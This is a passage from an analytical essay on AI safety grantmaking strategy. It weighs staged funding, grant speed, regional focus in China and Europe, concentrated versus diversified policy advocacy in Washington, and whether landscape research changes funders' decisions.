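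Staged funding is another way to buy information. Ten seed grants of $10m would cost $100m. If the funder first gives ten teams $1m each and then funds only the best three at $10m, it spends $40m. The saving is worthwhile only if the first year shows which teams are best, and that is difficult to judge here. Coefficient warns that founders will have limited feedback, because a nonprofit has no growing revenue to show that its work is succeeding and nobody can directly observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. It still encourages teams to apply for seed money after only three months if they are making progress. By then a team can show a prototype or an interested partner, but it can hardly show that it has reduced the risk of catastrophe.

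Coefficient accepts this because it thinks delay would make its grants less useful. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Coefficient approved the $10m for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. Fast decisions make sense when a project would at worst be useless, but they are harder to defend when it might do harm, because careful checks are the main way to notice the danger beforehand.

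Funders also disagree about what the field is short of. Project Tailwind's organisers think the bottleneck is talented people, especially founders. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which advertises jobs at Coefficient, argues that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but depend on a tiny number of advisers who can find and vet projects. Both could be right, but each claim comes from people who were recruiting for the role they call scarce.

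### Astralis in Asia and Europe

Astralis, a Swedish and British foundation that takes no money from major AI companies, chose its main areas partly by region. It says it funds neglected work, and it concentrates on AI safety expertise and international cooperation in Asia, including China, and on AI safety and governance in Europe. Its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, and the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI. Manifund's profile of Astralis doesn't include figures on how much other funders give in these regions.

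At least two of the named grantees had already attracted another large funder, so they had not been overlooked, though they may still have needed more money. In 2025 SFF recommended $336,000 for the Singapore hub and $400,000 for the Simon Institute.

The claim is stronger for China. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety work there has almost no money, although the country has 539 billionaires and many graduates who would like such jobs. A 2016 law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. This makes it hard to fund independent organisations even when donors are willing.

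The rules that keep funders out of the area therefore also make it less tractable, and a foreign fund is unlikely to find them easier than a Chinese billionaire does. Paying for a hub in Singapore, or for meetings between Chinese and foreign researchers, avoids some of the difficulty. Philanthropic funding is also a poor measure of the amount of safety work in China, since the government takes the lead and technical research is still growing.

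The best argument for working in Europe is probably its importance. The EU's AI Office has strong legal powers but may lack the resources to use them. Helping to implement an existing law is also more likely to have an effect than campaigning for a new one. Astralis suits this work because officials have less reason to suspect that it speaks for an AI company.

Neglectedness can change quickly, however. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50m over three to seven years to a new AI safety fund in Berlin, which a map made that summer would not have included. The fund has no geographical focus, but European applicants now have another funder close by.

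### One bet in Washington, or several

Even funders who agree on a region and a problem have to decide whether to back one strategy or several. In *The Flood* (July 2026), Leicht argued that AI safety money in Washington is too closely tied to a single tactical bet. A handful of advocacy groups expect Congress to offer better terms as states pass laws and voters pay more attention to AI, so they try to defeat weak compromises now. They have also joined a very broad alliance to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws, which includes child safety groups, labour unions and right-wing populists. Most of these allies would never accept a deal that gave up state laws in return for narrow safety rules.

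Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented in June 2026. It would have created a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI and increased funding for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that did not discuss the draft's safety measures.

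Leicht admits to liking the draft, but thinks it would probably have failed anyway. The greater harm is that other politicians who care about AI safety but are willing to make unpopular trade-offs may conclude that any new proposal will attract a hostile advertisement. Leicht does not blame the existing groups, since each has to choose a strategy and none can cover them all. Leicht's remedy is for new donors, many of them employees of AI companies, to fund a wider range of organisations before most of their money arrives, so that both parties and all the main presidential candidates have someone to work with.

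One argument for concentration is that a single well-known group can afford experienced lobbyists, and legislators will take its threats and promises more seriously. Safety groups also lose bargaining power if their opponents can deal with whichever one demands least. Coefficient Giving makes a similar case for large bets in research. It gave Resolution $160m because it was highly confident in the team and wanted to "bet big from the start".

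How a funder should divide money between campaigns depends on how quickly extra money loses its effect. If the first $10m for a campaign raises the chance of a good law by 10 percentage points and the next $10m adds only 4, the second $10m is better spent on a weaker campaign where it would add 6. But if a campaign needs $15m before legislators notice it, splitting $20m equally between two campaigns means neither gets noticed. The first calculation also assumes that the campaigns' effects add up. If one group campaigns for a bill and another against it, their efforts may largely cancel out.

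Funding both sides of a question makes more sense in research than in politics. Berger and Oehlsen describe funding both a group that found that language models could help untrained people develop new pathogens and RAND, which found no substantial increase in the risk of a biological attack at the time. The studies looked at somewhat different conditions, and readers could learn from both. If a funder paid for advertisements both for and against Trahan's draft, the main beneficiaries would be the television stations that ran them.

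Leicht's argument is therefore strongest for projects that do not conflict with one another, such as briefing candidates from both parties or developing several versions of a law before a vote. It is weaker once legislators are considering a particular bill. If donors cannot tell whether giving up state laws for federal rules would do good or harm, a careful study of that trade-off should come before more money for either side.

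Backing several strategies would not protect the field from a crash in AI shares. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose most of their value within two years. One commenter reported an AI model's estimate of 10 per cent but would have guessed higher. A founder whose two donors both own AI shares may be less secure than one with a smaller grant already in the bank.

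### Do maps change decisions?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of grants made with and without landscape research. The available evidence is mostly indirect. For example, Muehlhauser found the chip supply-chain reports informative but did not name a grant that they changed. Project Tailwind's list of missing institutions resembles the output of landscape research, but Coefficient's staff could have written it from their own experience.

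Coefficient says more about why it is giving faster and in larger amounts. Its reasons include changes in expert forecasts, rapid progress in AI, AI companies' growing revenue and the use of AI agents for coding. Coefficient also expects a wave of new donations and wants organisations to be ready to use it. That expectation concerns who will fund the field, so landscape knowledge probably influenced the timing of its grants, but the other reasons concern the technology and the companies that build it.

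Funders and founders sometimes change their plans because a project fails. Balsa Research, a small think tank that Mowshowitz founded, campaigns against the Jones Act. In its first two years it gave about $60,000 to two teams of academics, and neither has produced meaningful results. Balsa concluded that it had overvalued peer-reviewed papers and underestimated how hard it is to find suitable researchers. It then moved more research in-house and hired an analyst in Washington, who quickly opened friendly discussions with supporters of the law. Balsa might have learned from a good map of the field that promising economists have many other offers. But $60,000 was a fairly cheap way to find out, and Balsa could hardly have learned from a map how well its analyst would get on with the law's supporters.

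Landscape research can be worth its cost even if it improves funding decisions only slightly. If the findings from Open Philanthropy's $612,185 contract with Rethink Priorities moved $10m from one set of projects to another, the new projects would have to be only about 6 per cent better to cover the expense. If the findings changed no decisions, the foundation paid only for background knowledge. Readers cannot tell which happened, because the foundation has not published a list of the decisions the research affected.

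SFF could easily run a better test, since its recommenders already put numbers on every application. It could ask them to do this before and after they read a landscape report, then calculate how much money would go to different applicants. Giving the report to only half of them at first would help separate its effect from the effect of ordinary discussion. With about 12 recommenders in a round, the test would need several rounds, and it would show only whether decisions changed. Finding out whether the new grants did more good would take years and, as with the Nunn-Lugar Act, it would still be uncertain what would have happened anyway.
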